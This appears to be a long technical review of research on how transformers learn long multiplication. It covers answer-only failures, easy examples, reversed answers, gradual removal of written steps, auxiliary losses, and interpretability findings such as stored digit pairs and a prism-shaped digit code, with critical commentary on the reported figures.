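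Dziri and colleagues concluded that transformers match fragments of a calculation to fragments they have seen and don't learn the general procedure. To test this, they counted how often each step in the model's written solutions, with everything leading up to it, occurred in training. These counts were higher for problems the model got right. On four-digit by two-digit products, a size that the training with written steps had not covered, 82.3% of the correct answers came with at least one mistake in the steps, so the model can't have got those answers simply by following its own working.

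The counts show only a correlation. Products with small or repeated digits may have more familiar fragments and also be easier, so the model could do better on them even if it used a general method. The mistakes in the working are better evidence, but they come from a model tested on larger problems than it was trained on.

Dziri and colleagues also argue that errors accumulate. If each of *n* independent steps fails with probability ε, all of them succeed with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. At ε = 1%, the 25 partial products of two five-digit numbers would all be right only 78% of the time. But this argument doesn't rule out making ε very small through training. The fine-tuning experiment doesn't show that long products are unlearnable either, because the sizes GPT-3 failed on were missing from its training data.

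### Direct products in MathGLM

Later in 2023, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator*, reported much better results. They trained a family of models called MathGLM from scratch on 50 million arithmetic records. The models learned to work through long expressions one operation at a time, but they had to give each product in a single step, as in 1234*7809=9636306. This table shows the percentage of correct products by the number of digits in each factor:

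| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100 | 99.4 | 30.3 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| MathGLM, 10 million parameters | 91 | 85.8 | 77.8 | 79.7 | 41.6 |
| MathGLM, 100 million | 100 | 99.7 | 91.4 | 80.4 | 55.6 |
| MathGLM, 500 million | 99 | 99.9 | 93.7 | 90.0 | 59.6 |
| MathGLM, 2 billion | 100 | 99.9 | 98.3 | 94.9 | 89.9 |

In their abstract, Yang and colleagues claim "almost 100% accuracy" in multi-digit arithmetic, which overstates their results for five-digit products. Their smallest model got about 80% of four-digit products right in the plain format, while the answer-only model of Bai and colleagues got fewer than 1%. MathGLM's training data was far more varied, with many short numbers among the long ones, but Yang and colleagues did not test whether this mix explained the difference.

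### Large models since GPT-4

Newer large models multiply much better than GPT-4 did, at least when they can write out their working. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025, updated June 2026) informally tested models on seven products, asking each five times, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each answered all 35 questions correctly. The hardest product was 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. No model was marked correct on that one in May 2025, but a rounding error in the answer key at the time meant that a correct answer would have been marked wrong. The numbers are also so regular that the product may well appear in training text.

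Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, ran a larger test on models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Alibaba's Qwen family. They scored each problem's difficulty as the total number of digits times the number of nonzero digits. Accuracy was often close to zero for scores above 100, the score for two five-digit numbers without zeros.

Small models still do badly at long multiplication when they must answer immediately. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five small open models only enough room to write the answer. Qwen3.5-2B got 26.5% of three-digit by three-digit products right, and Gemma 4 E2B got 2.6%. When the Qwen model got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% for random wrong digits. The other model families showed no such pattern.

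### A long number times one digit

None of these tests shows how a network multiplies. In *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024) started with a one-layer transformer and the simpler task of multiplying a five-digit number by a single digit. Each column then has only one partial product, and the carry is at most 8.

They split the work into subtasks: multiply the two digits, find the carry from the column to the right, add it, and, in the hardest case, pass on a further carry that depends on the one received. In 47134 × 9 = 424206, the hundreds column gives 1 × 9 = 9, which produces no carry. Adding the 3 carried from the tens makes 12, so the column carries a 1 to the thousands.

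Qiu and colleagues sorted the training examples by subtask and plotted a loss curve for each. The loss fell first for products without a carry. The losses for products that produce a carry and for calculating the carry fell next, at about the same time. The loss for adding a carry stayed flat until the model could compute carries, and the loss for passing on a further carry fell last and was the noisiest. The model learned the highest and lowest answer digits before the four in between, which matches the order Zhao and colleagues found for the same kind of product.

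The attention weights formed a staircase like the one in Quirke and Barez's addition model. In the plain format, three heads covered three neighbouring digits of the long number and moved one place to the right for each new answer digit. In the reversed format they moved left, and one of the heads mainly attended to answer digits that the model had already written. Accuracy depended on both the format and the number of heads:

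| Format | 1 head | 2 heads | 3 heads | 4 heads | 5 heads | 6 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (%) | 66.2 | 85.3 | 89.8 | 90.1 | 91.1 | 91.2 |
| Reversed (%) | 83.6 | 96.3 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 100 | 99.9 |

Qiu and colleagues attribute the errors in the plain format to the three-column window, which is too narrow for carries that travel further, but this can explain only some of the errors. Once the multiplier and the next two lower digits are known, the remaining digits can change the carry in only 24 of 1,000 cases. These carries affect three answer digits, so the window could cause errors in at most about 7% of products, and closer to 2% if the model always chose the likelier carry. The model with three heads got 10% wrong, and doubling the number of heads barely helped. Something else must have limited it, perhaps the MLP or the short training of 2,000 steps.

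Reversal helps for the same reason as in addition, because the model can work out the carry from the digit it has just written. If the previous column's product is *p* and its written digit is *s*, that column received a carry of (*s* − *p*) mod 10. In the tens column of 47134 × 9, the product is 27 and the written digit is 0, so the column received a carry of 3. Its total was therefore 30, and the next column receives a carry of 3.

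### Where the rows overlap

This shortcut is less simple when both numbers are long. In column 3 of 9999 × 9999, the column sum is 324 and the written digit is 0, so the carry-in must end in 6. It could be 6, 16 or 26, which would make the carry passed up 33, 34 or 35. The model also needs the sum of column 2, which shows that the carry-in is between 24 and 26 and must therefore be 26.

One-layer models got none of the products of two five-digit numbers right in either format. With reversed answers, the units digit was always correct and the highest digit was correct 99.5% of the time, but the six middle digits were correct only 10 to 13% of the time, which is close to chance.

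To find the cause, Qiu and colleagues set some of the multiplier's digits to zero. In school multiplication, each digit of the multiplier gives one row, and the rows are then added. Two multipliers with the same number of free digits can make the rows overlap in different places:

| Free digits of the multiplier | Columns where the rows overlap | Accuracy there, reversed (%) | Accuracy in other columns (%) | Whole answer correct (%) |
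|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units only | None | – | 99.8 or more | 99.3 |
| Units and ten-thousands | 4 and 5 | 34 to 43 | 96 or more | 22.0 |
| Units and tens | 1 to 5 | 20 to 41 | 99.9 or more | 8.1 |

The second and third cases make a good comparison because both have ten partial products. The model could multiply by each digit but failed almost exactly where it had to add two rows. Qiu and colleagues conclude that one layer is not enough to hold and combine the intermediate results. The experiment shows where the difficulty is, but it doesn't prove their conclusion, since the right weights might exist without training finding them.

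### From 0% to 99.9%

Qiu and colleagues tried three ways to improve multiplication of two five-digit numbers. They added layers, reversed the digits of the answers, and included more easy examples, in which the multiplier has at most one nonzero digit.

| More layers | Reversed answers | More easy examples | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.0 |
| No | Yes | No | 0.0 |
| No | No | Yes | 0.0 |
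| Yes | No | No | 1.6 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 8.7 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 64.9 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 99.9 |

With more layers and reversed answers, the easy examples raised accuracy from 8.7% to 99.9%. Uniform sampling almost never produces such examples, because only 46 of the 100,000 possible multipliers have at most one nonzero digit. The paper mentions 2,000 training steps of 64 examples each, so only about 59 of the 128,000 examples would be easy.

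Each easy example contains only a question and its answer, so this is still answer-only training. But 57257 × 00400 = 22902800 is also one row of the long multiplication of 57257 by any number with a 4 in the hundreds place. The easy examples therefore teach the model the rows separately, without showing how they fit into a longer calculation. This reverses priming by adding easy cases to hard ones. The balance matters, because accuracy also fell when there were too many easy examples.

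The result matters because Bai and colleagues later got less than 1% accuracy on shorter products, even with numbers written in reverse and models of up to 12 layers. Small transformers evidently can learn long multiplication from questions and answers alone, at least with a suitable mix of examples. Researchers still disagree about which obstacle the easy examples remove.

Qiu and colleagues report no repeat runs with different random seeds, and they did not compare the easy examples with another kind, such as products of short numbers. They examined attention only in one-layer models, so nobody knows whether the successful network computes rows and adds them. If the stated figure of 128,000 examples also applies to the deep models, 99.9% accuracy on ten billion possible questions is remarkable and needs replication.

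It is also unclear how many layers the models in the comparison had. A separate experiment varied the depth:

| Layers | Plain (%) | Reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 97.4 |
| 8 | 64.9 | 99.6 |
| 12 | 79.1 | 99.9 |

Here even a two-layer model with reversed answers reached 33.6%, well above the 8.7% of the deeper model without extra easy examples. The two results are consistent only if the models in the depth experiment also had easy examples or some other help. The best plain-format figure, 64.9%, matches the eight-layer model's result, while the 99.9% figure matches the twelve-layer model's, so the comparison of remedies may mix two depths. This makes little difference to the conclusion, because reversed answers were far better at both depths.

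### The 2026 follow-up

In their 2026 study of arithmetic and human strategies, Qiu and colleagues returned to the one-layer model with reversed answers and replaced the output of one head at a time with its average. The table gives the loss on examples of each subtask:

| Head removed | Multiplying two digits | Finding the carry | Passing on a further carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
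| Head 0 | 0.315 | **7.846** | 0.784 |
| Head 1 | 0.632 | 0.979 | **6.161** |
| Head 2 | **5.552** | 1.258 | 1.116 |

Each subtask clearly has one main head, but the heads do not work independently. Although Qiu and colleagues call the other effects minor, a loss of 1.258 means the model typically gives the right digit a probability of only 28%. Models with other random seeds and optimizers behaved similarly, and models for 10- and 15-digit numbers had similar attention patterns.

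The follow-up also tests written steps. For 57257 × 51422, the model first writes the products of 57257 with each digit of 51422, and then the answer. With these steps, even a one-layer model got 80.2% of five-digit products right in the plain format and 99.6% with reversed answers. It still had to add all five products at once, the kind of step that seemed too large for Kasliwal's six-layer models, which did not use reversed answers.

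The new study is less clear about the easy examples, which it no longer mentions. It reports 79.1% for more layers alone and 99.9% for more layers with reversed answers, compared with 1.6% and 8.7% in the 2024 paper. Both new figures are identical to those of the twelve-layer models in the older depth experiment, which apparently did have easy examples, so Qiu and colleagues may have reused those results without mentioning the easy examples. If they did not, the results would mean that depth and reversal are enough. Training the twelve-layer model on uniformly sampled products, with several seeds, would settle the question.

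## Training signals that make long multiplication learnable

Easy examples help by changing which questions a model practises. Another method is to show the model written steps towards the answer, called a "chain of thought", during training and then remove them, so that the finished model answers directly. Researchers call this implicit chain of thought.

### Copying a teacher's internal states

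Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, using a fairly elaborate method. They began with a teacher, a model that writes out its steps before it answers. As the teacher writes, every layer produces an internal state at each written token, and these states form a grid with one row per layer and one column per token.

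The rest of the training has three parts:

1. A student model learns to answer from the question and a selection of the teacher's states, without seeing the written steps.
2. An emulator, which is another network, learns to predict those states from the question alone. Its loss is the squared distance between the predicted and the real states.
3. The researchers connect the emulator to the student and train the pair on questions and answers.

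The selection runs along the diagonal of the grid, from the first layer at the start of the steps to the last layer at the end. The emulator's lower layers therefore reproduce early steps and its upper layers later ones. On four-digit products, the diagonal gave 100% accuracy on validation questions, but using only the first column gave 29.9%. That column comes from a marker before the steps, when the teacher has not yet written any of its calculation. The same network got 29% with answer-only training, so these early states seem to have added nothing.

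With this method, GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model already trained on text, got 97% of four-digit products right but only 10% of five-digit ones. The 24-layer GPT-2 Medium got 96% of both. Deng and colleagues suggest that the model needs enough layers for the calculation. However, the limit may come from compressing the steps into one state per layer, because a simpler method soon got much better results from the 12-layer model.

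### Removing the steps from the left

In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) use a single model, without the teacher and the emulator. They first train it to write all the steps, then gradually remove the steps from the training text, starting from the left. The first row below is an example from their code repository, *Internalize CoT Step by Step*, with equals signs as separators. The other rows show the same example later in training. Every number is written with its units digit first.

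| Tokens removed | Training text for 3719 × 3349 = 12,454,931 |
|---|---|
| None | 9173 × 9433 = 17433 + 067841 (132281) + 0075111 (1397921) + 00075111 = 13945421 |
| First 24 | 9173 × 9433 = 5111 (1397921) + 00075111 = 13945421 |
| All 46 | 9173 × 9433 = 13945421 |

The steps are the rows of school multiplication, with running totals in brackets. In the usual digit order, the first row is 33,471 (3719 × 9), the second is 148,760 (3719 × 40), and their total is 182,231. At the middle stage, the model has to write the total of the first three rows, 1,297,931, after seeing only the end of the third row, so it must compute most of that total internally.

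Let *x* be the question, *z*₁ to *z*ₘ the written tokens, *y* the answer and *s* the number of tokens removed so far. The loss is then

−ln *P*(*y*, *z*ₛ₊₁, …, *z*ₘ | *x*)

Once *s* reaches *m*, only the answer remains. Deng and colleagues removed eight tokens per pass through the data, so the 46 tokens of a four-digit example disappear within six passes.

Each removal changes the task suddenly, which can ruin the training. To prevent this, Deng and colleagues reset the optimizer at each removal, because it scales its updates by averages of past gradients that no longer fit the changed task. They also sometimes removed a few more tokens than scheduled, to give the model some practice at the next stage. The number of extra tokens *o* had a probability proportional to e^(−4*o*), so it was zero about 98% of the time.

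Even with both devices, accuracy on seven-digit products briefly fell to zero, but it then recovered. It never fully recovered when Deng and colleagues left out either device, removed 16 tokens per pass, or removed the steps from the right. They suspect that the model can spread the early steps over all the positions of the question, but has to fit the last steps, which depend on the earlier ones, into the few positions just before the answer.

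The method brought GPT-2 Small close to the accuracy it had with written steps:

| Digits in each number | Tokens of written steps | Answer-only (%) | Steps written out (%) | Steps removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46 | 29 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 74 | 1 | 100 | 95 |
| 7 | 148 | 0 | 100 | 95 |
| 9 | 246 | 0 | 100 | 99 |

When multiplying two nine-digit numbers, the finished model answered 11 times as fast as a model that writes out its steps. It could not multiply eleven-digit numbers without writing any steps, but it got over 70% right when it still wrote out some of them.

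The 99% accuracy on nine-digit multiplication comes from a successful run and may not be typical. Deng and colleagues show two runs of this task that differ only in random seed, and one failed. They present the failure as a risk of removing tokens too quickly, but both runs removed eight tokens per pass, the same rate as in the main experiments.

Another limitation is the amount of training required. The paper states in one place that the written steps grow exponentially with the number of digits, but its own token counts grow roughly with the square of that number. Even so, removing all the steps for nine digits takes about 31 passes at eight tokens per pass.

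### The same network with and without steps

GPT-2's earlier training on ordinary text may have helped it. Bai and colleagues removed that possible advantage by training a model from random weights. It had two layers with four attention heads each, the smallest network in which they could get the method to work. They trained it on 80,800 four-digit products, reversing the digits of all numbers and removing eight tokens per pass. After 13 passes, it got all 1,000 test products right.

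An identical network trained on the same products without the steps got about 1% right, and training it for 60 passes did not improve this. A model with 12 layers and eight heads also got about 1% right.

The answer-only network did just as badly on the products it had trained on, so it had not simply memorized them. It was also large enough for the task, but training on answers alone did not find weights that work. The successful network's final weights would also solve the answer-only task, because the last stage of its training used the same text as answer-only training, with no steps.

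The result for 12 layers doesn't hold in every setup. In the 2023 experiments of Deng and colleagues, GPT-2 Small, which also has 12 layers, reached 29% accuracy with answer-only training, and GPT-2 Medium reached 76%. Both had learned from text first and trained on ten times as many products. Size alone doesn't explain their success, because the larger GPT-2 Large reached only 34%.

### Where answer-only training stalls

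Bai and colleagues plotted the loss for each answer digit in the failed run. Columns 0, 1 and 7 improved almost immediately, and column 2 improved later. Columns 3 to 6 stopped improving for the rest of the run.

They also measured the size of the gradient from each digit's loss, which shows how strongly that digit affects the weight updates. A digit's gradient almost disappears once the model predicts it with near certainty. After the model had learned the easy columns, practically all the remaining gradient came from columns 3 to 6, but their losses still did not fall. Training was therefore not favouring other digits over the middle ones.

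The number of partial products in a column cannot fully explain this order. Column 6 has only one, just like column 0, but it also receives a carry of up to 18 that depends on all the lower columns. The model needs the exact carry to predict column 6, which is the last digit of the column's total. Column 7 is the tens digit of the same total, so a rough estimate of the carry is usually enough.

The model may still have predicted the stalled digits better than chance. Its digit accuracy was 81%, so if it always got columns 0, 1, 2 and 7 right, and the 81% counts only answer digits, it got the other four right about 62% of the time. If the 81% also counts the fixed separator symbols, the model was less accurate on the middle digits, which would fit better with its exact-match accuracy of only 1%.

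### What "local optimum" means here

Bai and colleagues describe the stalled model as stuck in a local optimum, a set of weights from which every small change increases the loss, although a very different set would give a much lower loss. Training changes the weights in small steps, so it can't reach the better set.

There is good evidence that a better solution exists, because the same network reached one when the steps were removed gradually. To find out what the stalled solution lacks, Bai and colleagues changed one digit of the question at a time and measured how the scores for each answer digit changed. In the failed model, the middle answer digits did not respond properly to some of the lower question digits that they depend on.

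It is less certain that the model is at a local optimum, where no small change would improve it and the gradient over the whole training set is zero. The measured gradients of the middle digits were not zero, but the gradients of different digits and examples can cancel out. Bai and colleagues did not report whether they did.

A long, nearly flat stretch would produce the same loss curves. For example, the toy model with the loss ½(1 − *uv*)² is nearly flat around *u* = *v* = 0, but that point is not an optimum because increasing *u* and *v* together lowers the loss.

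Longer training did not end the stall in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, but this doesn't settle which explanation is right. A six-layer model with digits written in the ordinary way trained on about five times as many examples, counting repeats, as Bai and colleagues' 60 passes contained, and it still never learned the middle columns. The University of Chicago's *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes such models as stuck however long they train and however large they are, but Bai and colleagues' experiments covered only 60 passes and models of up to 12 layers.

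### Predicting the running column value

If the network lacks the right intermediate values, one could train it to compute them. Bai and colleagues did this by adding an auxiliary loss, which training minimizes along with the loss on the answer. The auxiliary loss's target for each column *k* is the running column value *v*ₖ.

They attached a linear readout to two of the four attention heads in the second layer. If **o**ₕ,ₖ is the output of head *h* at the position that predicts answer digit *k*, the readout is

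*r*ₕ,ₖ = **w**ₕ · **o**ₕ,ₖ

and training adjusts the vector **w**ₕ together with the network. The auxiliary loss is the mean squared error over both heads and all eight columns:

*L*_aux = ½ Σₕ ⅛ Σₖ (*r*ₕ,ₖ − *v*ₖ)²

The total loss is *L* = *L*_answer + λ*L*_aux, where λ is the weight of the auxiliary term. The readouts are used only during training, not to compute the model's predictions.

With this addition, the two-layer network got 99% of four-digit products right without training on any written steps. It again learned columns 0, 1 and 7 first, then columns 2, 3, 4 and 6, and finally column 5.

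How much help is this? For 3719 × 3349, the targets and answer digits are:

| Column | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running column value | 81 | 53 | 99 | 94 | 45 | 34 | 12 | 1 |
| Answer digit | 1 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The last digit of each target is the answer digit, which the ordinary loss already trains the model to predict. The extra loss adds information only through the remaining digits, which give the carry passed up to the next column.

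The squared error also gives the last digit very little weight. For random four-digit numbers, the running value in column 3 has a standard deviation of a little over 40. A readout that always got the carry right but had no information about the last digit would typically be off by about 3, so it would have less than 1% of the squared error of always guessing the average. The auxiliary loss therefore mainly trains the heads to represent the size of each column's total, and the model still has to learn the exact digit largely from the ordinary loss.

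The model learns without written steps, but training it still requires calculating eight intermediate values for every example. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this remedy is specific to multiplication. They did not compare it with other targets, such as the carry alone or the column sum without the carry-in. The experiment shows that running column values are enough to get training past the stall, but other intermediate values might work as well.

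### A theorem about removing steps

These experiments do not prove that removing steps has to work, but Huang, Zhu and colleagues proved in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (May 2026) that it does for a different task, *k*-parity. Each input is a list of *n* numbers, each 1 or −1. The answer is the product of the numbers at *k* secret positions, which are the same for every input.

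This is hard to learn from answers alone because the product of the values at all but one of the secret positions gives no information about the answer. Earlier work had proved that training with slightly inexact gradients cannot do noticeably better than chance unless the number of examples or gradient evaluations grows faster than any power of *n*.

Written steps make the task much easier. If the secret positions are 1, 3, 4 and 6, the steps are the product of the numbers at positions 1 and 3, the product of the numbers at positions 4 and 6, and the product of those two results. Each step depends on only two earlier values, so the model can use correlations to find the right pair.

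For *k* secret positions, the steps form a tree with log₂ *k* levels. Huang and colleagues remove a whole level at each stage, which takes log₂ *k* stages instead of *k* − 1. The theorem makes strong assumptions:

- *k* is a power of 2 and grows in proportion to *n*, and the network has one layer for each level of the tree.
- Training changes only the attention scores. In place of the MLP is a fixed function that turns the average of two values into their product, so it gives −1 for an average of 0 and 1 for an average of 1 or −1.
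- Fixed switches assign each level of the tree to one layer, and a mask lets each step attend only to lower levels.
- After each update, the weights are rounded to whole numbers, which keeps finished layers from changing.
- Each stage has at least about *n*^(2+ε) new examples for some small ε > 0, sufficiently accurate gradients and a prescribed learning rate.

Under these conditions, one update per stage is enough when *n* is large. The largest error on the test examples is at most exp(−Ω(*n*^(ε/16))) with probability 1 − exp(−Ω(*n*^(ε/2))), where Ω means "at least a constant times", so both the error and the chance of failure shrink rapidly as *n* grows. In an experiment with 30 inputs, 16 secret positions and four layers, the model reached 100% accuracy after 500 updates per stage.

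The theorem does not apply to multiplication. Each layer in the proof only has to find two positions, because the fixed function does the arithmetic. A multiplication model also has to learn how to multiply digits, add several products and calculate carries that can be larger than 1. The proof that parity is hard without steps does not apply either, because it depends on the secret set.

Huang and colleagues replace each removed step with a zero, which leaves the model a position to calculate in, whereas Deng and colleagues shorten the text as they remove steps. Levels are also harder to define for multiplication, although Deng and colleagues tried arranging the written steps as a tree. With that format, the model got 95% of nine-digit products right, slightly fewer than with the usual steps, and failed on 11 digits. They still removed the steps a few tokens at a time, so removing whole levels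 remains untested for multiplication.

### How much one has to know in advance

The remedies differ in how much knowledge of multiplication they require. Inserting spaces seems to require the least. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, a six-layer model trained only on questions and answers, in the plain format. A space between neighbouring digits raised its exact match from 1% to 89%, 80% and 78% with three different seeds. (The version without spaces had only one run.)

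| Method | What one must know about the calculation | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only, two or 12 layers | Nothing | About 1% on four digits |
| Spaces between digits | Nothing about rows or carries | 78 to 89% on four digits |
| Easy examples, with depth and reversal | Which questions isolate one row | 99.9% on five digits |
| Auxiliary loss | One useful value for each column | 99% on four digits |
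| Steps removed gradually | A complete written procedure | 100% on four digits, 99% on nine |

The table is not a fair ranking of the methods, because the networks and training sets differ. The experiment with spaces also used some knowledge of carries. Products with many carries are rare in random samples, so the researchers chose training examples that covered every number of carrying columns well. This selection should not explain the difference between the two formats, but the model might have needed it to reach 89%. With written steps, the model reached 100% in 13,000 training steps, while the runs with spaces took 100,000.

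A training method that requires less knowledge of the task can sometimes work for longer products. Deng and colleagues note that Shen and colleagues trained a model the size of GPT-2 Small to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits by mixing short and long products in the training data, without any written steps. This method only works when shorter versions of the same problem are available.

Removing steps requires a complete worked solution for every training example, but nobody has to decide which intermediate value matters or where in the network it belongs, so the method is easier to transfer to other tasks. On school word problems, GPT-2 Small got 13% right with answer-only training, 30% after Deng and colleagues had removed the steps, and 41% when it could write the steps out.

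## Inside models that multiply: stored partial products and a circular carry code

The two-layer network that learned to multiply as its written steps were gradually removed has to combine up to sixteen partial products internally. Bai and colleagues examined its attention, internal states and weights, and found that the first layer collects pairs of digits and the second gathers the pairs that each column needs.

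### Storing and fetching digit pairs

At each position, a first-layer head attends mainly to two digits, one from each number, and stores information about the pair in that position's residual stream. When the model predicts an answer digit, second-layer heads attend to the positions that store the pairs for that digit's column and all less significant columns. For every answer digit, these attention links form a tree with the prediction at the root and input digits at the leaves.

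The hundreds digit of 3719 × 3349 = 12,454,931 (*s*₂, or *c*₂ in the notation of Bai and colleagues) depends on six pairs:

| Column | Pairs | Digits | Column sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | *a*₂*b*₀, *a*₁*b*₁, *a*₀*b*₂ | 7 × 9, 1 × 4, 9 × 3 | 94 |
| 1 | *a*₁*b*₀, *a*₀*b*₁ | 1 × 9, 9 × 4 | 45 |
| 0 | *a*₀*b*₀ | 9 × 9 | 81 |

On paper, the units pass up 8, the tens then total 53 and pass up 5, and the hundreds total 99, so the answer digit is 9. A network could skip this sequence, because rounding down once at the end gives the same result:

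*v*ₖ = ⌊*t*ₖ + *t*ₖ₋₁/10 + *t*ₖ₋₂/100 + … + *t*₀/10ᵏ⌋

For the hundreds column, this is ⌊94 + 4.5 + 0.81⌋ = ⌊99.31⌋ = 99. If the stores held finished products, the second layer could approximate the running column value in one step by giving each column a tenth of the weight of the next higher column. This would explain how two layers can be enough, but nobody has shown that the trained heads use such weights.

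The model reads from left to right, so it can store a pair only after reading both digits. The seven separator symbols between the question and the answer could serve as extra storage. The failed model had the same symbols, so they were not enough by themselves.

The network that Bai and colleagues trained with an auxiliary loss formed similar trees, but it also had a second-layer head that attended at once to all the digits a column needs. The other successful model had no such head, so even the same small architecture seems to have more than one way to bring the digits together.

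### Changed digits and linear probes

Changing 3719 to 3718 changes the hundreds digit of the product from 9 to 5. Some changes of this kind did not affect the failed model's predictions for the middle digits, but each of the successful model's predictions responded to all the question digits that its column depends on. This contrast helps to locate the failure, but it does little to explain how the successful model works, because any model that gets every product right has to respond to the right digits, whatever its method.

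Bai and colleagues fitted linear probes to the states between the second layer's attention and its MLP. The probes recovered the running column value closely in the successful model but not in the failed one.

A probe has to be quite accurate to show that the network has multiplied, because the separate digits alone predict products fairly well. A product is not a linear function of its two digits, but for random digits the formula 4.5*a* + 4.5*b* − 20.25 accounts for 83% of the variation in *ab*. A probe that could read only the separate digits would therefore predict the hundreds column with a typical error of about 14. A much smaller error implies that the first layer's MLP has already turned the pairs of digits into something like products, since the second layer's attention can only take weighted sums of the values it retrieves.

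### Ten digits on a prism

Bai and colleagues also studied how the network represents digits. In a PCA plot of the final states, the ten digits form a pentagonal prism. Three coordinates are enough to describe this shape for a digit *n*:

(cos(2π*n*/5), sin(2π*n*/5), (−1)ⁿ)

The first two coordinates place the digits at the corners of a pentagon, where 0 shares a corner with 5, 1 with 6, and so on. The last coordinate separates even digits from odd ones, so the even and odd digits form two parallel pentagons. Kruthoff had found a similar pentagon in an addition model, but there the two digits at each corner differed along a direction that separated digits below 5 from the rest.

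A fuller description adds a constant and two waves of period 10, for a total of six Fourier terms. Bai and colleagues took the periods from *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025), which modelled numbers in large language models as a helix with a linear term and periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The six terms explained a median of 84% of the variation in the digit embeddings, 95% in the output weights of the last MLP, and 99% in the final states.

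For comparison, six functions fitted to ten random numbers would explain about 56% of the variation. The three results also overlap, because Bai and colleagues compared the weights and the final states with the digit embeddings before fitting, so any pattern in the embeddings carries over to the other two results. Adding the remaining frequencies made the fit perfect, but only because ten independent functions can fit any ten values.

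A good Fourier fit doesn't guarantee a usable code either. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network, on the same text. The LSTM's number embeddings had the stronger pattern of period 10, but a linear probe predicted a number's last digit from them no better than chance. Embeddings of numbers with the same last digit varied too much for the probe to detect the differences between digits. This can also happen in a transformer's later layers, where the same digit appears in many different sums, but not in a table of ten digit embeddings, where each digit has a single vector.

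### Two digits in one vector

An attention head that splits its attention between two digits outputs a weighted sum of their vectors. The table uses the three prism coordinates and, for simplicity, leaves out the linear map that the head applies:

| Digits | Product | Half of the attention on each | 80% on the first, 20% on the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0 | (0.65, 0.48, 0) | (0.86, 0.19, 0.6) |
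| 5 and 6 | 30 | (0.65, 0.48, 0) | (0.86, 0.19, −0.6) |

With equal attention, the two pairs give the same vector even though their products are 0 and 30, so later parts of the network could not distinguish them. Unequal attention separates them. Including the waves of period 10, which the three prism coordinates leave out, would also separate them.

With a split of 80 to 20, the 100 possible pairs form ten clusters, one for each value of the first digit. Each cluster is a smaller copy of the prism, with one point for each value of the second digit. Bai and colleagues found this nested pattern in the outputs of the trained heads and describe it as a Minkowski sum, the set of all points obtained by adding a point from one shape to a point from another.

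### From a pair to an answer digit

A weighted sum of two digit vectors identifies the two digits but is not their product. The account does not explain how the MLPs turn 7 and 9 into 63, how the network adds 63, 4 and 27 with the right carry, or how it gets from a running column value of 99 to the digit 9.

The prism would suit the part of this work that involves finding last digits. A number's last digit is fixed by whether the number is even or odd and by its remainder after division by 5, and each can be multiplied separately. For 7 × 9, odd times odd is odd, and the remainders 2 and 4 multiply to 8, which has remainder 3. The only odd digit with remainder 3 is 3, the last digit of 63. This method doesn't give the tens digit, 6, and the network needs the tens digits of the partial products to work out the carries.

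*Multiplication Beyond Groups* (Chen, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work on how a transformer multiplies two stored values. They trained one-layer models to multiply two numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number, usually 165. The embeddings grouped numbers by the factors they share with 165, and within each group the models relied mostly on a few periodic features. Each group follows the order of repeated multiplication. For remainders after division by 10, one such order is 1, 3, 9, 7, where each number is the last digit of three times the one before. In the model of Bai and colleagues, the digits follow their ordinary order instead, so that model probably multiplies in some other way.

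The evidence that the model stores and fetches digit pairs comes mainly from attention patterns, but activation patching could test whether it does. In 3719 × 3349, one could replace the stored pair *a*₁*b*₁ (1 and 4) with the pair 2 and 4 from another question. The hundreds column would then total 103 instead of 99. If the model fetches that pair to compute the hundreds digit, the digit should change from 9 to 3. The tens digit should stay the same because it depends on *a*₁ through a different pair.

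### A space before each digit

In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau looked inside a model that learned four-digit multiplication without ever seeing written steps. The network has six layers with four heads each, vectors of 256 entries and 4.8 million parameters outside the embeddings. It trained on a million products, with numbers padded to four digits, answers padded to eight, and the highest digit first. In the successful format, a space separates neighbouring digits, so 12 × 34 = 408 becomes:

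0 0 1 2 * 0 0 3 4 = 0 0 0 0 0 4 0 8

The three runs with spaces each reached 78 to 89% exact match in 100,000 steps. The single run of the compact format, which leaves out the spaces, reached only 1% in 200,000 steps. With only one compact run, bad luck is hard to rule out. If one run in four failed regardless of format, the compact run would fail a quarter of the time. Bai and colleagues also trained without spaces between digits and saw similar failures, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

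Satariyan and colleagues balanced the training products by the number of columns that receive a carry, from zero to seven. Products with few carries are rare under uniform sampling, though the researchers justified the balancing by saying that products with many carries are. The units column passes on a carry in 58% of random products, the highest column receives one in about 67%, and the columns in between nearly always receive one, so roughly a third of random products have all seven carries. Balancing must therefore have added mostly products with few carries, which tend to contain small digits and zeros and are easier, similar to the easy examples of Qiu and colleagues.

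In the compact format, the position that predicts the next answer digit also holds the digit just written. In the spaced format, the model predicts each digit from a space, which Satariyan and colleagues call the digit's prediction slot. They suggest that the spaces help because a slot is used only for prediction. This idea is relevant to why answer-only training usually fails.

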